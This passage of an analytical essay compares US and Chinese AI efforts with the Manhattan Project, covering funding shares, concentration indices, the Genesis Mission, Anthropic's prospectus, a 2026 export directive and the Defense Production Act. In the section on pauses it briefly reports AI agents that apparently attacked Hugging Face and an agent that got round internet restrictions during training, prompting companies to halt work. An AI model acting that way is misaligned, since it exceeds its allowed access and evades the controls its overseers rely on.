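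Departures need to be counted separately by career stage. If the approval requirement stops ten senior researchers from emigrating but prompts ten recent graduates to leave before they are put on the list of people who need approval, China's overall retention rate will not change.

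## Measuring funding and its concentration

An analyst can also look for a programme's spending, since even a programme that hides its researchers has to pay them. This would hardly have worked with the Manhattan Project. The public learned its cost only on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced that the country had spent two billion dollars on "the greatest scientific gamble in history".

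*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service study, compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the energy research that the US government had funded since the 1973 oil crisis.

| Programme (fiscal years) | Total cost, 2008 dollars | Average per year, 2008 dollars | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
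|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (1942–1946) | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo (1960–1973) | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy technology research (1974–2008) | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Energy research cost the most in total, Apollo took the largest share of the federal budget, and Apollo and the bomb project tie as shares of GDP. Total cost depends heavily on duration, and energy research had run for 35 years while the Manhattan Project lasted five. A programme's share of federal spending also depends on how much else the government is buying. If c is the programme's cost, G is federal spending and Y is GDP, then

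c/G = (c/Y) ÷ (G/Y).

Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took 0.4% of GDP in their peak years, but different shares of the federal budget. In 1966, Apollo's peak year, federal spending was about 18% of GDP, so 0.4% of GDP was 2.2% of the budget. During the war, federal spending was about 40% of GDP, so the same 0.4% was only 1% of the budget. (Stine's notes give 1946 as the bomb project's peak year, but federal spending had fallen to about a quarter of GDP by then, so her percentages fit 1945 instead.) Share of GDP is the fairest measure of how much of a country's resources a programme used in its peak year, though it doesn't show how long the programme lasted.

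These figures depend on what counts as part of the programme. By Stine's count, Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in funding in 1966. Including the whole agency would raise the peak share of federal spending to about 3.3%. Early budgets are also a poor guide to final cost. Planners first estimated that the atomic bomb would cost about $148 million from 1942 to 1944, but the project cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much.

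Stine also points out that the government was the customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, whereas energy research has to produce things that private buyers want. AI is closer to energy in this respect, because customers and investors pay for much of it. An analyst therefore has to ask what share of the money comes from the state.

### State share and concentration

The state share is the fraction of all spending on an activity that comes from government, or G / (G + P) if government spends G and everyone else spends P. The concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared shares of all participants. It equals 1 if there is only one participant and 1/n if n participants have equal shares. An analyst can calculate it for funders, who supply the money, or for developers, who spend it.

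Imagine a country that spends $100 billion a year on AI. Three companies put in $40 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion of their own money, and five small companies put in $1 billion each. The government adds $5 billion through a contract with the largest company. The state share is 5%, and the index for funders is

0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.05² + 5 × 0.01² = 0.293.

The largest company also spends the government's $5 billion, so the index for developers is 0.333, the same as for three companies of equal size. A few firms therefore do nearly all of the work, although the state pays for little of it.

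In another imaginary country, the government spends $10 billion a year on AI, divides it equally among 20 laboratories, and nobody else spends anything.

| Country | State share | Index for funders | Index for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three large companies | 5% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Twenty state laboratories | 100% | 1 | 0.05 |

None of these numbers measures who controls the research. The ministry that funds the 20 laboratories might dictate every experiment or let each laboratory choose its own.

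A hidden programme would affect the measures differently in the two countries. Suppose each government secretly spends another $10 billion at a single new site. In the country with large companies, the true state share is 15/110, or 13.6%, nearly three times the published figure. In the country with state laboratories, the state share stays at 100%, but the true index for developers rises from 0.05 to 0.26 because half the money goes to one place. Where the state already pays for everything, a secret project is therefore easier to detect by tracing where the money goes than by identifying who supplied it.

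### Genesis and the four big spenders

The first awards under the Genesis Mission, made in December 2025, totalled about $320 million. A later call for applications offers about $293 million. According to a Department of Energy presentation, small teams can receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and larger teams $6 million to $15 million over three years. If the department spent the whole $293 million on the larger awards, it could fund between 19 and 48 teams, and none would receive much more than 5% of the money. The funding would be spread across many recipients, as in the country with 20 state laboratories, but on a far smaller scale.

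CoinGeek, citing the news agency UPI, reports that the mission's total budget is $1 billion, with $500 million coming from the Japanese government. CoinGeek does not say which years this covers or cite any law that provides the money, so the figure is unconfirmed. If it is right, American taxpayers would be paying for only half of an American national programme, and the state share would depend on whether the analyst counts the Japanese government's money as well.

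The published awards leave out some of the spending. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, will fund the security-related challenges separately. The department is also acquiring new computers through partnerships with Nvidia, AMD and Oracle, and the awards do not show what the companies contribute.

Even a large error in these figures would be small compared with what private companies spend. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after the first quarter. That is 725 times the reported Genesis budget. American GDP is somewhat above $30 trillion, so a programme that matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4% would cost at least $120 billion a year, about a sixth of what the four companies planned to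 spend.

The $725 billion is worldwide spending, and not all of it is for AI. Amazon's share includes warehouses, and all four companies buy computers for other services such as online storage, search or advertising. Capital spending also excludes most salaries, which research awards often cover. Still, if only a tenth of the money went to AI in the United States, that tenth would be more than 70 times the reported Genesis budget.

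Because the concentration index counts only these four companies, it can't fall below 0.25, its value if they all spend the same amount. A fair index for American AI would also include OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and many others, and would have to avoid counting the same money twice when one company rents computers from another.

### Why Chinese state funding is hard to count

Most Chinese state support for AI does not appear as AI grants in published budgets. Much of it goes through guidance funds, investment funds that a ministry or local government sets up with some public money, hoping that banks, state companies and private investors will add more. The funds' managers then buy shares in promising companies.

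*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, CSET, 2021) counted 1,741 of these funds by early 2020. They had a combined target of about 11 trillion yuan and had raised about 4.8 trillion. Adding up announced targets would therefore give more than twice the amount raised, and fund managers had not necessarily invested all of that. National funds also invest in local ones, so adding the two together can count the same money twice. A fund may also eventually sell its shares in a company at a profit, in which case the state gets back more than it invested.

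Local governments offer AI companies cheap land, discounted electricity and vouchers for computing time. The terms vary by city, and officials do not always publish them. Several levels of government may support the same company, each under a different heading.

Loans from state banks produce large headline figures. In January 2025, Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years for companies in the AI supply chain. But borrowers have to repay loans, so the subsidy is only the interest they save. A company that borrows 10 billion yuan at 3% when a private lender would have charged 5% saves 200 million yuan a year, or 2% of the loan.

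Tax relief is also a subsidy, even though the government pays nothing out. Chinese companies that qualify as high-tech pay 15% tax on their profits, compared with the usual 25%. A company with a profit of 10 billion yuan keeps an extra 1 billion, and the government does not record that as AI spending. Military spending on AI is even harder to trace, because China's published defence budget gives no figure for it.

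Estimates range from a few billion dollars a year to several hundred billion, largely because researchers count different things. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019), also of CSET, used a narrow definition and estimated that the Chinese state spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018, including military work. The range is wide because they had to infer much of the spending from partial records. The estimate is also old and leaves out most state support for companies through investment funds, cheap loans and data centres.

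Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* that state-backed funds invested about $184 billion in more than 9,600 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $8 billion a year, though the funds invested much more in the later years. Many of these companies, including makers of facial-recognition systems, have never tried to build a frontier model.

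The figure most comparable with the American companies' capital spending is a 2025 forecast by Bank of America. Its analysts expected China's AI capital spending to reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year ($84 billion to $98 billion), with the government supplying up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion), or as much as 57% to 67% of the total. That total would be less than a quarter of what the four American companies spent on capital projects in 2025. This is one bank's forecast, and the state share depends on whether the state includes companies it owns, such as China Mobile, which builds data centres and sells services to paying customers.

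Studies of China's industrial policy in general give much larger numbers. *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022), a report for the think tank CSIS, added together direct subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit, state investment funds and other support for all industries. The total for 2019 was at least 1.73% of GDP, or $248 billion. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, put the cost of cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land at about 4% of GDP a year. The gap between the two estimates is larger than any plausible AI budget. State spending on AI cannot be worked out from either study, but they show that an estimate based only on research grants would leave out most kinds of Chinese support.

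It seems safe to say that the state pays for a much larger share of AI in China than in the United States. Because a precise figure for the Chinese state's share would be misleading, an analyst should give a range and list the kinds of support it includes.

### Anthropic's prospectus

American companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their finances. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became the first independent frontier developer to do so when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. It updated the prospectus in November, shortly before its shares began trading.

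Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.33 billion in the same period of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic treats its computers as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides them, so outsiders cannot tell from these figures how much computing power went into any particular model.

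The cost of future computing is less clear, because Anthropic blacked out its total commitments in the public filing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares two outside estimates. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, and said that Anthropic would owe about 80% of it whether or not it used the computers. MarketWatch's figure of up to $807 billion includes spending that Anthropic may never make. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a third figure. Comparisons between such commitments and a government budget should first separate the payments a company must make from those it can avoid.

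An analyst can also use the filing to estimate who has paid for Anthropic's work so far. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore spent only about $9 billion more than it had earned. Its revenue from the start of 2023 to June 2026 was about $21 billion, according to annual figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. By this rough estimate, customers had supplied more than two-thirds of the money Anthropic had spent. To find the state's share, an analyst would need to know how many of those customers were governments.

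According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), the founders write in the prospectus that Anthropic works with the US federal government, many state governments and American allies. The work includes child services, social security administration, cybersecurity and intelligence collection. Accounts of the prospectus give no total for government revenue. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion and that no customer accounted for more than 10% of it, so no single government customer can have paid more than about $3.3 billion in that period.

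That limit is weaker than it looks because Anthropic might count each federal agency as a separate customer. Sales through other companies also make buyers harder to identify. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud providers, which rent out computers and resell access to Claude. An agency's purchase also differs from a research grant. A welfare office that pays for help with paperwork may help fund the next model without having decided to support AI research.

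Double counting is also likely when cloud companies invest in their own customers. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Suppose Google invests $1 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic spends it on Google's computers, and Google uses the payment to buy more chips. An analyst who adds up the investment, the computing costs and the capital spending will count $3 billion of AI spending, although Google bought only $1 billion of chips.

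Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is more than twice the cost of the Manhattan Project, about $33 billion in today's prices. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports that Anthropic issued about 956 million of the 980 million shares and existing shareholders sold the rest. At $83 a share, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees. It raised another $26 billion privately from a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon.

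Private investment can include state money. The Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's GIC, both state investment funds, joined an Anthropic funding round in September 2025. These investments could count as state funding of AI, but they do not make Anthropic part of an American national programme, and they do not obviously make it part of a Qatari one.

### When the government pays less and demands more

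Control over money is only one of the four powers of centralised control, and a government can use the others without spending much. In its dispute with the Trump administration, for example, Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Freedom Bunker reports that, according to the prospectus, the Pentagon also suggested it could use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to drop its limits.

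The administration was therefore buying less from Anthropic, or trying to, while demanding more control over what the company's models could do. An analyst who watched only the state share would have thought the government was losing interest in Anthropic.

Withholding business has not so far made Anthropic drop its limits. The company accepted the lost revenue and sued. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely agreed with the company in August, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September. The designation could also put off private customers. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned investors of lost revenue and disruption to its business.

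A direct government order had a much quicker effect. In the summer of 2026 it required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most capable models. Jan Karstens, a software executive, told ITPro that Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. The government did not need to own shares in Anthropic or buy anything from it to have this effect.

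## What can be observed in the United States

The Commerce Department, which has no national AI programme of its own, issued the order that shut off Anthropic's best models in June 2026. The Energy Department has one, the Genesis Mission, but its purpose is to apply AI to science, and private companies build the frontier models. The evidence of secrecy, centralised control or a single goal in the American effort therefore differs between the two departments and the companies.

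### The Genesis Mission on paper

Genesis has two leaders under Trump's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The Energy Secretary is responsible for carrying out the mission within his department, and the president's science adviser provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. The secretary, Chris Wright, put his under secretary for science, Darío Gil, in charge of the initiative, according to a department release on the website of NETL, one of the department's laboratories.

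Wright can set priorities and pool the department's resources. Participating agencies must use the mission's computing platform, but only as far as the law, their budgets and their existing missions allow. In seven places, the order makes the work depend on funding from Congress. Genesis therefore has some central command within the department but relies mostly on coordination outside it. Even within the department, contractors run 16 of the 17 national laboratories, much as the University of California ran Los Alamos for Groves.

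The mission's main task is to build the platform. The order makes Wright responsible for it and does not divide the work among the laboratories. According to the department's release, the 17 laboratories, industry and universities will build it together. The platform will combine supercomputers, secure cloud computing, federal datasets, AI agents, robotic laboratories and models trained for particular sciences. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a "closed-loop" system. In such a system, a model might propose a new alloy, a robotic laboratory would make and test it, and the result would become training data for the next proposal. The order does not call for a general-purpose model to compete with the companies' models.

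Wright had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges (the mission now has 26) and 90 days to identify the computers he could use. He had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. His first annual report to the president was due by 24 November. The order does not require anyone to publish that report, so the public might never learn of a missed target.

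Companies take part by agreement. The order mentions cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory contributes staff, equipment and facilities, but no cash, to joint work with a company. Wright must set rules on trade secrets and on who owns discoveries, including those from AI-directed experiments. In December 2025 the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. Federal law allows commercially valuable results of a cooperative agreement to stay confidential for up to five years, so some results of a public programme can be kept secret for commercial reasons.

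Outside collaborators must follow the rules on classification, privacy and export control, and Wright has to vet everyone who uses the platform. Some of the data will certainly stay secret, since the 17 laboratories include the ones that design nuclear weapons. But the order provides for student researchers and foreign collaboration, and it lists publications among the mission's results. The evidence therefore shows that Genesis's existence and purpose are not secret, though some of its data is. It does not show how much classified work the platform will support.

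Britain's public effort is much smaller. Its Fundamental AI Research Lab is to receive up to £40 million over six years, an average of at most about £6.7 million a year. Three years of funding at that rate would be somewhat more than the largest award a single Genesis team can win. If the lab's scientists choose their own questions, the lab is closer to a research grant than to a national programme.

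### Thirty days to look at a model

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a procedure for examining powerful models before their release:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
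3. A developer that agrees to take part gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that hospitals or banks, for example, can fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer. Much of the rest of the order deals with protecting government computers, with the first deadlines on 2 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

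The classified tests are a clear but narrow example of the state keeping its methods secret. Outsiders cannot see where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it evenly. There is good reason for this secrecy. Attackers could learn from a published test which abilities matter, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. The order also requires the government to protect the companies' secrets, through rules on confidentiality and on risks from its own staff. In the Manhattan Project, the government mainly guarded its own secrets.

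Participation in the procedure is voluntary, and the order states that the procedure does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials keep their powers under other laws, however, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the US government had told it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes the statement). Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only a few days earlier. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it to far fewer customers.

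The government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software weaknesses. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive under its export-control powers. This was the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

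Anthropic's statement cited only "national security authorities". The usual basis for such controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers software and technology as well as goods. Under the department's rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". It is less clear that using a model counts as receiving it, since the weights never leave the company's servers. The department had earlier advised that using software on someone else's computers is not normally an export of that software. A company could challenge such a directive on these grounds, but in the meantime it would have to keep its product unavailable or risk penalties.

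Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported within hours. Many users reach Claude through other companies' software, which sends requests automatically and makes nationality hard to check. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

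Being able to take a frontier model off the market gives the government substantial power over one main decision, but the method may work less well a second time. Companies now have a reason to build systems that check customers' nationality, and a company with such a system could obey the same directive while still serving its American customers. The directive also left Anthropic with the weights and the computers, and its other models stayed available.

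The ban on foreign employees could matter more in the long run. A laboratory that cannot let some of its researchers work on its newest model will improve that model more slowly. The effect depends on how many of its researchers are foreign nationals and on whether the ban covers permanent residents, whom ordinary export rules treat much like citizens. An export directive gives the government a cruder version of Groves's power to decide who worked on the bomb, since it can exclude people by nationality but cannot assign anyone to a task.

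The directive also gives companies a strong reason to volunteer for the June review. A company can decline to show its model to the NSA, but it then risks launching the model and losing access to it days later.

### Pauses that companies chose

In 2026, the companies stopped more of their work than the government did. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, after discovering that its own AI agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted some tests and training because of similar concerns. The Press Trust of India reported a wider pause at OpenAI in September, after an agent in training got round internet restrictions.

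| Stop in 2026 | Who decided | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department for foreign nationals; Anthropic for everyone else | Use of two models | About 18 days |
| OpenAI, August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models nearing release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
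| Anthropic, August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident of its new safeguards |

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. The company's pauses covered training, which the Commerce Department's directive did not. On this evidence, the developer of a frontier model has the power to start and stop its training.

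A company that pauses can also restart whenever it likes. The safety board that Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for a government project would have had the final say on resuming work, whereas OpenAI's leaders judged for themselves when their new safeguards were good enough. Competition limits how long a company can wait. If one company stops for two months while its rivals continue, it loses customers to them, and the country's AI development hardly slows.

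### What the Defense Production Act might permit

An export directive can only stop a company from providing a service. In its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon wanted to make the company provide one, and suggested it could use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to get military supplies made quickly. Several of its powers might apply to AI.

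| Power | Possible use | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Putting defence orders first | Making an AI company serve the Pentagon before other customers | Whether it can force a company to supply a version it does not sell |
| Allocating materials, services and facilities | Giving one project most of the country's advanced chips | Whether Congress meant to allow so much control of a civilian market |
| Demanding information from industry | Requiring reports on large training runs | Whether it covers regular reporting by a whole industry |
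| Sponsoring agreements between competitors | Letting companies coordinate on safety | Whether the agreement serves national defence |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the government's power to demand information. It required reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had properly tested it in court.

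The dispute with Anthropic was over the first power. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, or refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale. If Anthropic's limits on military use are only contract clauses, the company can argue that the Pentagon is rejecting its terms. If Anthropic has trained the limits into Claude, it can argue that the Pentagon is ordering a model that does not exist yet. It could also argue that forcing it to retrain Claude would compel speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

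The government could reply that the act covers services as well as goods, that it defines national defence broadly, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations through its terms of sale. The last point is the strongest, because the act would be of little use if any company could escape it by writing a suitable contract. But the priority power plainly covers delivering an existing product sooner, and redesigning a product against its maker's wishes is much further from that. The broad reading seems the weaker one, although courts often defer to the executive on defence.

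A single AGI project would depend more on the power to allocate materials. The president can use this power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. Advanced chips might well qualify. Taking so many of them that no private company could train a frontier model would go much further, and a court could apply the major questions doctrine and require clearer permission from Congress.

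The act also once let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, even in wartime. A president who wanted to take over an AI company outright would therefore need a new law or a Supreme Court willing to rule differently.

### An accord and a new name

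On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign. Microsoft rents out vast amounts of computing power, so the accord does not include an important part of the industry.

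The one-page accord commits the companies to internal controls on their models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that oversees both. The auditors and the internal teams report to the company's own board, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it gives the government no evident way to overrule a company that ignores its auditor.

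The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which could create legal problems for them. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The Defense Production Act may help, because it gives competitors a defence against such suits when they act under a government-sponsored agreement. Officials used that provision in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Rivals would not immediately undercut a pause that several companies had agreed on, and the government could make such a pause much easier by sponsoring the agreement, without ordering anyone to stop.

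On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an "era of super intelligence". The order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The two terms have the same legal meaning for now, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), and the order places no obligation on private parties.

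The new name makes the American effort sound more like a single-goal programme than it is. Under the order, "superintelligence" covers everything the law already called artificial intelligence, including the chatbot that another order of the same day adds to a government website to help people find federal services. The word usually means a system far beyond human ability, and a government that announced a race to build one would have a goal of the kind the US-China Commission proposed. The science adviser had until late November to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can adopt it, and the order does not specify whether he has to publish his proposal.

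The change also affects searches of federal documents. Results for "artificial intelligence" will fall steeply from October 2026, which could look like a programme becoming more secretive. The Pentagon's AI office has become the Super Intelligence Office and moved to a new web address, but its programmes and contracts continue as before (ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). Searches that cover periods before and after the change need both the old and new names.

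### What the Super Intelligence Force can command

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its task is to coordinate federal agencies' efforts to keep the country ahead in AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Four officials lead it and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

| Leader | Main job | What that job controls |
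|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (chair) | Director of National Intelligence | The main intelligence budget and the agencies' priorities |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Investigations and lawsuits over competition and consumer protection |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary at the Pentagon | Military research and the Pentagon's AI office |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Rules for hiring federal staff |

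The Super Intelligence Force's members include Vice-President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Each official keeps the powers of their own office. Ferguson can investigate a company and Hegseth can cancel its contracts, as they could before the Force existed.

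The Force's powers appear slight. The White House has released few details, and public knowledge of its charter comes mostly from the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays that reporting, says the Force will leave industry with the main role in managing risk and recommend ways to strengthen the government's response under existing authorities. It has no known budget for building models, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not be a research laboratory. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who welcomed Clayton's appointment, complained that nobody yet knew what authority the job carried, or whether it included reviewing the most advanced models (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*).

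The Force's first product is a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, due within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Its subjects include threats to energy, transport, farming and water. Under the reported charter, the Force will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. Such a law would give officials information they now get mostly when a company chooses to share it. Trump can extend the Force's work beyond the 120 days or pass it to an agency.

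A coordinating committee whose members obey a common superior can still command, as Zhou Enlai's commission did in China's bomb programme. Trump could tell his officials to carry out whatever the Force decides. But the Force is weaker than Zhou's commission because no federal department employs the people who build American frontier models, so an instruction to every department would not reach them directly. It is also weaker because none of its four leaders runs the Department of Commerce, which stopped Fable 5, or the Department of Energy, which runs Genesis.

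The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, announced on 5 November. It organises the department's AI cases and is its main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). At its request, prosecutors should notify it before seeking charges in AI matters. This gives a few officials in Washington more influence over which companies and people the government pursues, which is a form of central control over law enforcement but not over AI development.

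Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He shares the urgency behind the Manhattan Project comparison, but the Force he leads has almost none of that project's organisational features. Its aim of holding a lead also fails the test for a single goal, because a country has to keep defending a lead and no event comparable to the explosion in New Mexico would mark the end of the Force's work.

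The public evidence contradicts the idea that frontier AI in the United States is under centralised control. Companies and their investors supply most of the money, hire the researchers, and own or rent the computers. The government has shown that it can stop a model from being used, but not that it can direct how one is built. The evidence also contradicts the idea of a single goal, because Genesis has 26 challenges, the Force has an open-ended aim, and the companies sell products to millions of people.

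### Classified work and security clearances

Some government work with AI companies is secret. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had already introduced models for customers who handle classified information. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, it said engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would take part. The public therefore knows that this work exists and roughly what it may cost, but not which tasks the models perform.

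Other contracts are for more routine work. ExecutiveGov reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for work on its data platform, which covers data operations, cybersecurity and a service desk. None of these tasks involves training a frontier model, though an analyst who saw only the total might suspect a much more ambitious project. The order is worth nearly three times what Genesis offered in its latest call for applications.

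In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the reserve, including Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Kevin Weil, then of OpenAI. The scientists at Los Alamos had resisted being put in uniform. The executives serve part-time as advisers, and the Army announced their names, so the commissions are evidence of close ties between the Army and technology companies, not of a hidden programme.

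A secret AI project that used company researchers would need security clearances for them, but the published clearance totals do not identify AI researchers. Around four million people hold American clearances, so clearing 2,000 researchers in a year would raise the total by about 0.05%, far less than its normal variation. Job advertisements that ask for clearances are more informative, though companies also need cleared staff to serve ordinary military customers.

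The evidence on secrecy is mixed. The US government has announced its main AI programmes, orders and task forces, sometimes with great ceremony. It keeps secret the tests used to decide which models count as dangerous, the details of its classified contracts and much of the Force's charter. The evidence does not show whether a separate secret project exists, because classified contracts and engineers with security clearances would exist either way.

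### Bills before Congress

Congress could give the government firmer powers than the accord does. The FRONTIER Act, which it was considering in October, contains many of the accord's principles, including internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. A law could make these compulsory and let a regulator enforce them, but the companies would still control their own money, staff and research. Two bills from Bernie Sanders go further. One would give a public fund a half stake in the largest AI companies, and the other would suspend the development of advanced AI.

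Any pending bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the members elected in November take their seats, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and restart the committee work. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has objected that the Super Intelligence Force is no substitute for a lasting strategy that Congress has authorised.

Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI, but some states have acted on their own. Illinois has passed a law on safety audits for AI developers, and California created a process in October for validating the auditors. A company that trains frontier models in the United States may have more binding duties to state governments than to the federal government.

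## What can be observed in China

The Chinese programme that most resembles the Manhattan Project is reportedly building a chipmaking machine, not an AI model. China's best-known models come from private companies that compete for customers and publish the weights of much of what they build. Better chipmaking machines would eventually provide more chips for training, but secrecy around the machines is not evidence that a secret model exists.

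### The machine in Shenzhen

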